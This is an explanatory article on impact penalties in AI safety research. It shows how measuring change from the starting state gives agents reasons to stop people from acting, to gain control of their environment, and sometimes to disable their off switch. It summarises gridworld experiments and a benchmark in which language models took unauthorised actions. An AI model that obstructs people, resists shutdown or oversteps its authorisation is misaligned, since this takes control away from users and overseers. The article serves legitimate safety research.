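# When AI impact penalties measured from the starting state lead an agent to stop other people from acting

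## What is an impact penalty, and what is it measured against?

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward when the world changes in ways the agent's task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives what has become the standard example. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on where the box ends up, breaking the vase does not lower it. Going around the vase takes longer, so the robot will probably knock it over.

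The designer could subtract some reward for breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. The designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", as Amodei and colleagues put it, but the reward left out the constraints. Researchers call the broken vase a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the agent causes and its task does not require. The difficulty of listing every side effect is related to the frame problem in classical AI, which is the problem of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged.

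*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward a designer ought to write into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers tend to get it roughly right because they are thinking about it. The second covers how to behave in the environment whatever the task is, and designers can easily leave something out of it. An impact penalty is a crude substitute for this second part. It is based on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to be bad than good.

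Current language models already cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the model changed or sent something the user had not authorised, for instance by cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked about one. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but this includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and the benchmark counted the goal as met by default. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs overstepped. The benchmark checks whether actions were authorised, not whether they were harmful, so some of these oversteps may have been trivial. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for worse cases among coding agents, in which the agent finishes a benign task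 but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files.

Some tasks require irreversible changes, though. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but a robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, whereas it has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible acts would therefore rule out the omelette even if someone wanted it. This is why most proposals in this literature penalize change rather than forbid it.

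### The penalised reward

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. A state s is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward ten steps away is multiplied by γ¹⁰. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

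With an impact penalty, the agent's total reward at each step is

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward, and s′ is the baseline, the reference state from which the penalty measures change (not the next state, as in much writing on reinforcement learning). The deviation measure d measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. The notation leaves out time steps. Strictly, the penalty compares the state that the action leads to with the baseline for that same moment.

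The designer has to rely on the weight β alone to make the robot spare the vase but break the eggs. Suppose going around the vase reduces the robot's reward by 1 point, the omelette earns 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs produces a deviation of 0.5, counted once. Then any β between 2 and 100 makes the robot go around the vase and still cook. The formula doesn't represent which change the designer intended, so the robot will cause any side effect if the task's reward is large enough. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, identified this problem in their own earlier proposal, which also subtracted a scaled penalty from a goal (U = u − μR). They responded by capping the goal's value while leaving the penalty unbounded.

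### Three baselines

We still have to choose s′ and d, and the two choices are separate. To illustrate the choice of baseline, s′, suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with a vase on the table and a closed door. A few minutes later a person takes the vase home, as she would have done whether or not the robot moved. The robot then opens the door, and with its latest action it rolls from the doorway into the corridor, carrying its box. In the actual state, the vase is gone, the door is open and the robot is in the corridor. Each of the three common baselines gives a different state to compare this one with.

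| Baseline | Vase | Door | Robot and box | What counts as change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-state | on the table | closed | at the starting place | the vase, the door, the robot's position |
| Initial inaction | gone | closed | at the starting place | the door, the robot's position |
| Stepwise inaction | gone | open | in the doorway | the robot's last move |

The initial-state baseline is the state in which the agent started. It is the simplest baseline to define because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise. Amodei and colleagues called it very naive in 2016, because an agent with this baseline would resist every source of change, including other agents. The next section covers this tendency, which is called the interference incentive.

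The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since it started. The person would still have taken the vase in that case, so the robot isn't penalized for its absence. Armstrong and Levinstein took "doing nothing" to mean that nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. In later work, it mostly means that the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's mere presence can make a difference, as when a robot standing motionless in a doorway blocks people's way.

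The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action, with everything before that unchanged. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it so that the agent would be penalized for each action once, when it acts, and not again at every later step. The open door in the example is already part of this baseline, so it adds no further penalty. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is already falling in the baseline by the time it hits the ground, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, which runs both the actual state and the baseline state forward, with the agent doing nothing in each, and compares the two futures.

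Turner and colleagues interpret the three baselines as three assumptions about how the world comes to be in good order. The first is that it was already in good order when the agent arrived. The second is that processes already under way will put it in order if the agent doesn't interfere. The third is that those processes, including people, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

The "initial-state" and "initial inaction" baselines, which *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists one after the other, are easy to mix up. The initial-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, while the initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Other papers use different names. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) wrote of the "starting state" and "inaction" baselines, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau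 and colleagues, 2020) used "initial mode" for a comparison with the initial inaction baseline. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "initial" alone whether the reference world has stood still since the agent began.

### Three ways to measure the distance

One could count the objects that have moved, but a penalty of that kind depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constant on one description and always changing on another. The deviation measures that matter here look instead at what the agent could still do from where it is. They start from reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

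R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γᵣ is a discount factor just for this purpose. In words: pick the policy that gets from x to y best, and score it lower the longer it takes. A state is perfectly reachable from itself, with a score of 1, and a state that the agent can never get to scores 0. If γᵣ is 0.99 and the robot needs ten steps to put a box back, the reachability of the old arrangement is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90. If it has smashed the vase, the score is 0.

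Setting γᵣ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching a given state. The box then scores 1, since the ten steps no longer lower its score. A penalty built on this version applies only to effects the agent cannot undo, while the discounted version also adds a small penalty for effects that are inconvenient to undo.

Unreachability is the most direct deviation measure to build from this:

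UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Unreachability measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. If a task involves anything irreversible, the measure reaches its maximum of 1 with the first such act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues made the same criticism of rewards for reversibility in 2020, noting that a robot that has to break an egg anyway would lose no more reward by also setting the kitchen on fire.

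Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the single target with every possible state:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states in it. The measure is the average, over every state x in S, of how much less reachable x is from the current state than from the baseline. States that are no less reachable count as zero.

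A world of three vases, each whole or broken, illustrates the difference. It has eight states, and if reachability is undiscounted, the agent can reach all eight while the vases are whole, since it can break any of them. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states with that vase broken, so the relative reachability penalty is 4/8. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 7/8. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases. Relative reachability is therefore sensitive to the amount of damage, although not in proportion, since the first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty and the third adds only 1/8. It also implausibly treats every state as equally worth reaching, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

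The box test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small simulated worlds for testing safety methods, illustrates the same point with a less artificial choice. To reach its goal, the agent must push a box out of the way. It can push the box down into a corner, where it sticks for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. Both pushes make the exact starting state unreachable, because even after pushing the box back the agent is standing on the wrong side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 either way, and the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for the corner push, because every state with the box anywhere else becomes unreachable. Computing this measure exactly requires the reachability between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond such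 toy worlds.

Attainable utility, due to Turner and colleagues, widens the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals:

AU(s; s′) = (1/|G|) · Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

G is a set of other reward functions, which represent goals the agent is not pursuing. For each of them, V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if it switched to that goal, and the sum runs over all the goals in G. The set need not contain the goal the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and report that five were enough to discourage side effects in their small test worlds. They take this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. As in relative reachability, only the agent's own abilities count.

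The two formulas also differ in how they treat gains. Relative reachability as written above is truncated, meaning that the "max(…, 0)" counts losses and ignores gains. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes any change, including an improvement. Either measure can take either form. Penalizing gains can keep an agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the agent would be shut down if it did nothing. By avoiding the shutdown, it can do far more than in the baseline, and a truncated penalty ignores that gain. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the initial inaction baseline, agents with the truncated versions of both measures disabled the off switch, and agents with the absolute versions left it alone. However, absolute penalties also discourage changes that people would welcome.

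Turner and colleagues argue for an impact penalty because it keeps options open in case the designers later correct the reward. Another reason to want one is that an agent should not itself cause harm, whatever other people do. The two reasons support much the same conduct when only the agent is acting, but different conduct when someone else is about to change the world.

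## Why does measuring change from the starting state give an agent a reason to stop people?

With the initial-state baseline, the reference state is the starting state, s₀, at every time step. In the earlier example, a person takes the vase home soon after the robot starts work. Once she has left, the current state differs from s₀, so the penalty goes up even though the robot never touched the vase. It stays up at every later step because the vase is on the table in s₀. If the robot takes the vase out of her hands, or stands in the doorway until she gives up, the penalty stays close to zero. A robot that maximizes its reward therefore has a reason to stop her.

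The penalty can't treat a person's actions differently from the agent's, because d(s; s₀) only compares two states and doesn't depend on who caused the difference between them. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, gave the example of a sandwich in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. If a person eats the sandwich, the agent can no longer reach any state in which something else happens to the sandwich. The agent loses as much reward as if it had destroyed the sandwich, and it can avoid the loss by taking the sandwich away first.

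The agent can learn to stop people without having a concept of a person or of who owns the vase. A reinforcement learning agent tries many courses of action and repeats those that get more reward, and it gets more reward in the runs where the vase stays in place. It would learn to hold a window shut against the wind for the same reason.

If the agent can reverse a change that a person makes, it can wait and undo it afterwards. Otherwise, it has to stop the person beforehand to avoid the penalty. So the penalty gives the agent the most reason to interfere when someone is about to do something irreversible.

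### An example with one vase

The numbers below are invented for illustration, although Krakovna and colleagues worked through a similar calculation with two breakable vases in 2018. The vase is always in one of three states: in place on its shelf (H), on another shelf (S), or gone for good (G). In one step, the robot can move the vase between H and S or get rid of it from either shelf. The vase can never return from G. The example leaves out the positions of the robot and the person.

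Take undiscounted relative reachability first, measured from H. The robot can reach all three states from H, and all three from S. From G it can reach only G. The penalties before multiplying by β are

at S: (0 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0

at G: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

The robot therefore has a reason to stop the person from taking the vase away, but not from moving it to the other shelf.

With a reachability discount γᵣ of 0.9, a state that is one step away scores 0.9 instead of 1:

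| Reachability from | of H | of S | of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At S, the robot has lost a little access to H, since it now needs one step to get there. It has gained a little access to S, but relative reachability ignores gains. At G, it has lost H and S altogether:

at S: (0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.033

at G: (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.633

Now the robot has some reason to stop the move as well, although the reason to stop the removal is 19 times as strong.

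"Gone for good" here means that the robot can't get the vase back, even though the person who took it home can still put flowers in it. If the robot could fetch the vase from her house in ten steps, the undiscounted penalty for the removal would drop to 0, and the discounted one to about 0.40. The penalty for the same act by the same person therefore depends on the robot's ability to reverse it.

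### How the penalty adds up

The agent pays the penalty at every time step, so a lasting change costs it far more than the figures for a single step suggest. Let c be the task reward that the robot gives up, once, to block the person, and let n be the number of steps that remain when she would take the vase. Blocking her pays if

c < n · β · d(G; H)

With β = 1, γᵣ = 0.9 and c = 5, the removal lowers the robot's reward by 0.633 per step, so blocking it is worthwhile if at least eight steps remain. A move to the other shelf lowers the reward by 0.033 per step, so blocking it is worthwhile only if more than 150 steps remain. But the robot doesn't need to block a move, since it can put the vase back afterwards. If putting it back lowers the reward by 0.2 points, undoing the person's move this way is worthwhile when at least seven steps remain.

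If the run never ends and the robot discounts later rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 per step, the weights on all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The robot's total penalty is then about 63 points if the vase is removed and about 3 if it is moved. At β = 1, the robot would give up a task worth 50 points if that were the only way to keep the vase in the room.

Lowering β does not reliably fix this, because β is what Lindner and colleagues call a global scale, which applies to every deviation alike. Suppose the robot loses 1 point by walking around the vase, and β is just large enough to make the detour worthwhile. The penalty is just as large, and lasts as long, if the person takes the vase away. So the same β also makes the robot block her whenever it loses 1 point or less by doing so. If it loses no points by blocking her, any β above zero is enough.

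The usual ways of choosing β make this worse. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested starting with a very large β, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent starts to do something useful. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the largest β in their search that still let the agent complete its task. This is sensible if only the agent can do damage, because a large β keeps it from breaking the vase to finish sooner. When other people are around, a large β also makes the agent willing to give up more to stop them.

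Blocking people one at a time also takes many actions if many people pass through the room. Krakovna added, in a comment that the AXRP host read out, that an agent with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and to prevent people from removing options. The room example supports her point, because a robot that locks the door has to act only once, however many people would have come in. If the robot has the key, locking the door hardly reduces what it can reach, so the penalty is small.

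### Maximizing options

Relative reachability measured from the initial state is closely related to a reward for having many options. To see this, leave out the truncation, so that gains in reachability can offset losses. Write A(s) for the average reachability of all states from s:

A(s) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ R(s; x)

The deviation from the initial state is then the difference between two averages:

d(s; s₀) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ [R(s₀; x) − R(s; x)] = A(s₀) − A(s)

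The first term, A(s₀), is a constant, because the starting state doesn't change. The agent's total reward per step becomes

r(s, a) + β · A(s) − β · A(s₀)

If every policy runs for the same number of steps, the last term doesn't affect which policy is best. (If the agent can end the run early, the term lowers the total reward with each step the run lasts.) The agent is then maximizing the task reward plus a bonus for A(s), which measures how easily it can reach other states, averaged over all states. Minimizing the penalty is therefore the same as maximizing the agent's options.

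Because the baseline has dropped out of the problem, the result also applies to methods that don't measure change from the starting state. In the simplest version of their future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for how well it could carry out a task it might receive later. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely. The reward is therefore β times average reachability again, up to a weighting over time, and the agent has the same reason to stop anyone who removes options. They say that maximizing empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states, would likewise discourage irreversible side effects and encourage interference. Penalizing empowerment doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, an agent might then break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

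Designers have largely moved away from the initial-state baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it because it can penalize changes that the agent didn't cause, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common baseline in work on side effects. But a designer who rewards an agent for keeping its options open can create the same incentive without ever writing down an initial-state baseline. These options are only the agent's own, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes of the future-task method and attainable utility, so A(s) doesn't include what the person can do with her vase at home.

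### What truncation changes

The published form of relative reachability truncates, so it isn't quite a reward for options. In the vase example, the robot has an average reachability of (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.933 from either shelf, and 1/3 once the vase is gone. The table compares the penalties, all measured from H, under the truncated version, a version that uses absolute differences, and plain unreachability.

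| Deviation measure, with γᵣ = 0.9 | Vase on the other shelf (S) | Vase gone (G) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, no truncation | 0 | 0.600 |
| Relative reachability, truncated | 0.033 | 0.633 |
| Relative reachability, absolute | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| Unreachability | 0.1 | 1 |

Without truncation, moving the vase incurs no penalty even though reachability is discounted, because the robot is now one step further from H and one step closer to S, and the two changes cancel out. An agent that only maximizes its options has no reason to prefer one shelf over another for the vase.

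With truncation, the robot is still penalized for being further from H, but being closer to S no longer reduces the penalty. When γᵣ is below 1, the truncated penalty is zero only in the starting state, because from anywhere else the agent needs at least one step to get back. Naiff and Goel describe the result as an incentive for the agent to force the environment back to its initial state. When γᵣ equals 1, the penalty is zero in every state from which the agent could still reach everything it could reach at the start.

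Truncation also removes the agent's reason to acquire options it never had. Suppose a person is about to unlock a storeroom that the robot couldn't enter before. Without truncation, the robot gains reward when she unlocks it, and would have a reason to open the door itself if she didn't. With truncation, the robot gains nothing from the new options. With absolute differences, the robot is penalized for them, so it has a reason to stop her from unlocking the door.

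Every version sets the penalty for losing the vase at 0.6 or more, so the agent has a reason to keep it in the room whichever version is used. The choice of version does considerably affect what else the agent will do.

### A formal definition of an interference incentive

For some years, researchers explained interference mainly by example. Krakovna and colleagues defined it formally in 2020. They start from a default policy π′, such as taking the no-op at every step, and assume that the agent should depart from it only to complete its task. Departing for any other purpose is interference.

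To find out whether an agent has an incentive to interfere, set the task reward to zero everywhere. The agent then receives only its auxiliary reward r_aux, which for an impact penalty is −β · d. The value of a policy π in this world is

W_π(s₀) = E[Σₖ γᵏ · r_aux(sₖ)]

where sₖ is the state after k steps and the sum runs over all steps from 0 onwards. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int does better than the default:

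W_π_int(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should get the most reward by following the default. If it could get more by doing something else, the auxiliary reward is the cause.

In the vase example, the robot's default is to do nothing, and the person takes the vase during the first step unless the robot blocks her. With undiscounted relative reachability and γ = 0.99, the default incurs no penalty at step 0 and a penalty of 2/3 · β at every later step, for a discounted total of 66β. If blocking always works, a robot that keeps blocking her incurs no penalty. Since 0 is more than −66β for any positive β, the robot has an interference incentive under this definition. The definition ignores any task reward the robot would lose by blocking her, so an agent may have the incentive but not act on it because it would lose too much task reward.

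The definition of an interference incentive also covers more than stopping people. For example, a robot could be alone in a room where nothing changes unless it acts. With truncated relative reachability, doing nothing keeps the penalty at zero, its minimum, so the robot has no interference incentive. Without truncation, the robot might earn more reward by moving to the middle of the room, where it can reach most things a little faster, and that move counts as interference even though it bothers no one.

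On AXRP, Krakovna called the definition a candidate and said she didn't think it was the final answer. The host, Daniel Filan, observed that it only specifies which policy should be best when there is no task. Once there is a task, the agent has to depart from the default, and the definition doesn't rank the ways of doing so. For example, a robot crossing a restaurant departs from the default of standing still whether it goes past a diner's plate or knocks it off the table.

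Chance causes a further difficulty, which Krakovna and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. Averaging the default outcome over both possibilities gives the wrong comparison in each. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the default to be best for each possible chance outcome, for example by fixing the random seed of a simulation, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulated environment.

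### How strongly options favour the status quo

The same paper contains a two-state example that lets us see how large the incentive is. The agent starts in x₀. Action a moves it irreversibly to x₁, and action b keeps it in x₀. The default policy always takes a. The states are abstract in the paper, but we can read x₀ as the vase being in the room and x₁ as the vase being gone. Action a then lets the person take the vase, and action b blocks her.

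The auxiliary reward comes from two possible later tasks. With probability F(0) the agent will have to reach x₀, and with probability F(1) it will have to reach x₁. From x₀, the agent would earn 1 on the first task, since it is already there, and γ on the second, since it needs one step. From x₁, it would earn 0 on the first and 1 on the second. While the current task is still running, the method multiplies these figures by β(1 − γ), because it treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step. Both policies earn the same reward in the first state. After that, the totals are

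following the default: γβ · F(1)

staying in x₀: γβ · (F(0) + γ · F(1))

Staying put is better whenever F(0) + γF(1) is larger than F(1), which simplifies to

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is one hundredth of F(1), so the default earns more than staying put only if the agent is more than 100 times as likely to need x₁ later as to need x₀. If both tasks are equally likely, the default earns 0.495β and staying put earns about 0.985β, almost twice as much.

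The odds are so uneven because one mistake loses far more reward than the other. If the agent stays in x₀ and then needs x₁, it arrives one step late and loses only 1% of the reward, while if it lets the change happen and then needs x₀, it loses all of it. This is the usual reason for keeping options open, and it applies to any irreversible change that the agent could also bring about later. The comparison is the same at every step, so an agent that stops the person from having the vase will keep stopping her indefinitely.

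Truncation has a further effect in this example. Suppose we measure relative reachability from x₀ and weight the two states by F(0) and F(1) instead of equally. Without truncation, the penalty in x₁ is F(0) − (1 − γ)F(1), which is positive under the same condition as above. With truncation, the second term disappears because easier access to x₁ is a gain, so the penalty is F(0). The truncated version therefore gives the agent a reason to block the change if there is any chance that it will need x₀, even if it is a million times as likely to need x₁.

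### Why unreachability sometimes gives no reason to interfere

In the vase example, unreachability gives the robot an even stronger reason to block the removal than relative reachability does, because the removal would raise the penalty from 0 to 1. This holds only while the robot could otherwise still return to the starting state. If something else has made that impossible, the penalty is already at its maximum and the removal can't raise it.

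If the room also has a candle that burns out during the first step whatever anyone does, there are six states, one for each combination of vase and candle. After the first step the robot can never return to the start, so unreachability is 1 whether or not the person takes the vase, and the robot gains nothing by blocking her. The relative reachability penalty still differs between the two cases. With γᵣ = 1, the robot could reach four states from the starting state: the start itself and the three with a burnt candle. If the vase is still there after the first step, the robot has lost access only to the start, and the penalty is 1/6. If the vase is gone, it has lost access to three of the four, and the penalty is 1/2. Blocking the person therefore reduces the robot's penalty by 1/3 · β per step.

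Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner, because the agent can never restore the starting arrangement. A post on DeepMind's safety research blog, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, compares the stuck penalty to a movement penalty, which charges the agent the same amount at every step. This may encourage the agent to finish quickly but has no other effect.

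On AXRP, Krakovna called the sushi result an artifact of the gridworld, and a slightly different layout would have produced the interference she expected. Outside a gridworld, however, a penalty based on exact states would be stuck at one value nearly all the time, whatever the agent did, because, as Filan remarked, no agent could put every air molecule back where it was. Such a penalty would never give a robot a reason to stop a person or to walk around the vase.

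Unreachability is therefore useful only if it works with a coarser description of the world or gives credit for getting close to the target state. An appendix to the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues defines reachability in the second way, so that the agent scores more the more similar its state is to the target. On any sensible measure of similarity, a room with a vase and a burnt candle is closer to the starting state than a room with a burnt candle and no vase. The penalty is then lower if the vase stays, so the robot again has a reason to stop the person from taking it.

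## Has this interference been observed in experiments?

Experiments have shown this interference, but only in small simulated worlds. Three studies from 2018 to 2020 placed an agent in a grid where a simulated person was about to eat or receive something. Agents penalized for change from the starting state, or rewarded for keeping their options open, prevented it.

### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues describe the first grid in the 2019 revision of their 2018 paper. A conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi moves one square to the right after each action the agent takes. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats the sushi. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can walk to the goal without touching the dish, or push the dish off the belt on the way by stepping onto its square. The two routes take the same number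 of steps, and the agent loses no points for moving.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward each action leads to in each state and corrects it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 9,000 episodes with less and less random exploration, and then for 1,000 with none. The researchers gave each agent a score that it never saw, where 1 means reaching the goal and leaving the sushi alone, and 0 means taking the sushi off the belt. They tried each of the three baselines with each of the three deviation measures and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

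With the initial-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1. Unreachability didn't produce interference even with the initial-state baseline, because its penalty stayed at the maximum whatever the agent did. Whether a penalty was truncated or discounted made little difference. This fits the earlier calculations, in which every version of relative reachability gave the agent a reason to prevent a permanent loss.

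An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no reason to prefer either route and mostly happened to take the harmless one. So the penalty made the agent interfere consistently, rather than occasionally and by accident.

The way the researchers chose the penalty's weight makes this result more convincing. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on the hidden measure. This selection favours the penalty, yet the initial-state versions still scored 0. We should expect this, because the agent gave up nothing by interfering. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would give up to interfere.

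The same paper has a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and all penalties with the initial-state baseline did well. In both grids, these penalties favour keeping the object from reaching the end of the belt. The designers wanted the agent to rescue the vase but leave the sushi alone, and the penalty doesn't represent that difference. The initial inaction baseline had the opposite problem. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back, for a score of 0.

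### Taking a detour to interfere

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues changed the layout so that taking the sushi off the belt made the agent's path to the goal longer. An agent rewarded only for the task therefore never interfered.

This study tested the future-task method, which gives an agent nearly the same incentive as the initial-state baseline (see the previous section). The researchers compared the basic method with a version that filters out any future task that would become impossible by default, such as one involving sushi that the person was going to eat.

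| Auxiliary reward | Interferences per episode, exact calculation (10 seeds) | Interferences per episode, learned approximation (50 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| Future tasks, with filter | 0 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

Without the filter, the exact agent took the detour and removed the dish in every episode. Krakovna and colleagues checked that each exact agent had converged to the best possible policy for its reward, so the interference was not a failure of learning.

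The learned approximation used a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could reach a given state. Agents using it interfered less often, but I don't think this shows that approximation weakens the incentive. The network seems to have made agents follow their auxiliary reward less reliably, whether that reward favoured good behaviour or bad. In another grid, the network-based agents broke a vase 0.12 times per episode, while the exact agents never did. The 0.05 interferences that remained with the filter are probably errors of the same kind.

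The detour reduced the agent's reward only slightly. The task was worth 1 point, and with a discount factor of 0.99, each extra step reduced that by about 1%. The researchers also chose a large β, which made interference more likely. The experiment therefore shows only that an agent will accept a few steps' delay to stop a person.

The filter didn't increase side effects. In the grids that tested for broken vases and badly placed boxes, the learned agents had exactly the same averages with and without it. Nothing in those grids changes unless the agent acts, so the filter had nothing to remove.

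### A pallet on its way to a person

In 2019, Turner and colleagues used a different grid and a different kind of agent. They had in mind a factory robot that shouldn't get in the workers' way. A pallet slides towards a person, and the agent stops the pallet if it touches it. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and the researchers subtract 2 points from its hidden score if it stops the pallet.

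The penalized agents in this comparison planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, rather than learning by trial and error. They used the attainable utility penalty, calculated from 30 randomly generated goals. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. The table shows the results in five grids for each baseline and for an ordinary agent with no penalty.

| What the agent should do | No penalty | Initial-state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
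|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crate out of a corner | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoid bumping into a walking person | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave the off switch alone | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back in danger | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Let the pallet reach the person | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the initial-state agent blocked the pallet. The three penalized agents had the same goals, planning method and penalty weight, so the baseline must have caused the difference. This is the clearest evidence from the three studies. It also shows a planning agent interfering in a different layout, which makes it less likely that the sushi results depended on a quirk of Q-learning or of that one grid.

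The initial-state agent also avoided bumping into the walking person, which would have removed her from the simulation's grid. Its penalty discourages large changes from the starting state, and her removal and the pallet's arrival are both such changes. An agent could therefore do well on a test of whether it harms people and still obstruct them.

### Does the agent resist being switched off?

We might also expect an agent with the initial-state baseline to resist a person switching it off, because once off, it can do almost nothing that it could do at the start.

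Turner made a related argument in a comment on a forum post by Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum). Another commenter had suggested comparing each outcome with the current state. Turner liked this baseline but said it leads to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting someone switch it off would greatly reduce what it could achieve.

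The experimental results on the initial-state baseline conflict. Turner and colleagues designed an off-switch test in which the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables the switch. They found that their initial-state agent disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues also used this test, but found that under every penalty with the initial-state baseline, the agent did not disable the switch, "probably because this is an irreversible action".

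A simple calculation shows how all of this can be true. The figures are invented. Suppose that disabling the switch makes half of all states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.5, and that being off makes almost all of them unreachable, for a deviation of about 1. If the agent disables the switch, it carries on for ten steps. Moving around adds no penalty, and for now there is no task. The total penalties are

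| How the penalty counts | Agent disables the switch | Agent lets itself be switched off |
|---|---|---|
| From the current state, so each change counts once | 0.5β | β |
| From the starting state, and the episode ends at shutdown | 5β | β |
| From the starting state, and the penalty continues for ten steps after shutdown | 5β | 10β |

In the first row, Turner's case, the agent disables the switch because that is a smaller change than being shut down. In the second, disabling the switch is irreversible, so it adds to the penalty at each of the ten steps, whereas shutdown ends both the episode and the penalties. The agent does better by accepting shutdown. In the third, nothing ends the penalties early, and the agent again does better by disabling the switch.

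Suppose the agent also has a task worth 50 points that it can complete only if it stays on. In the second row, disabling the switch then gives a total of 50 − 5β and accepting shutdown gives −β, so the agent disables the switch if β is below 12.5. This effect of β probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. Krakovna and colleagues picked the β that gave the best hidden score in each grid, so they would have found a weight at which the agent accepted shutdown if one existed. Turner and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.67 in their comparison, although they scaled the penalty differently, so their weights can't be compared directly with β. The studies also differed in how the agents learned or planned, which may also have contributed to the conflict.

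If a designer would set up the reward as in the third row, raising β makes matters worse, because the agent then has more to lose from being off. The result can therefore depend on how a simulation implements shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues similarly noticed that, with the initial inaction baseline, the difference they had found between truncated and absolute penalties didn't hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

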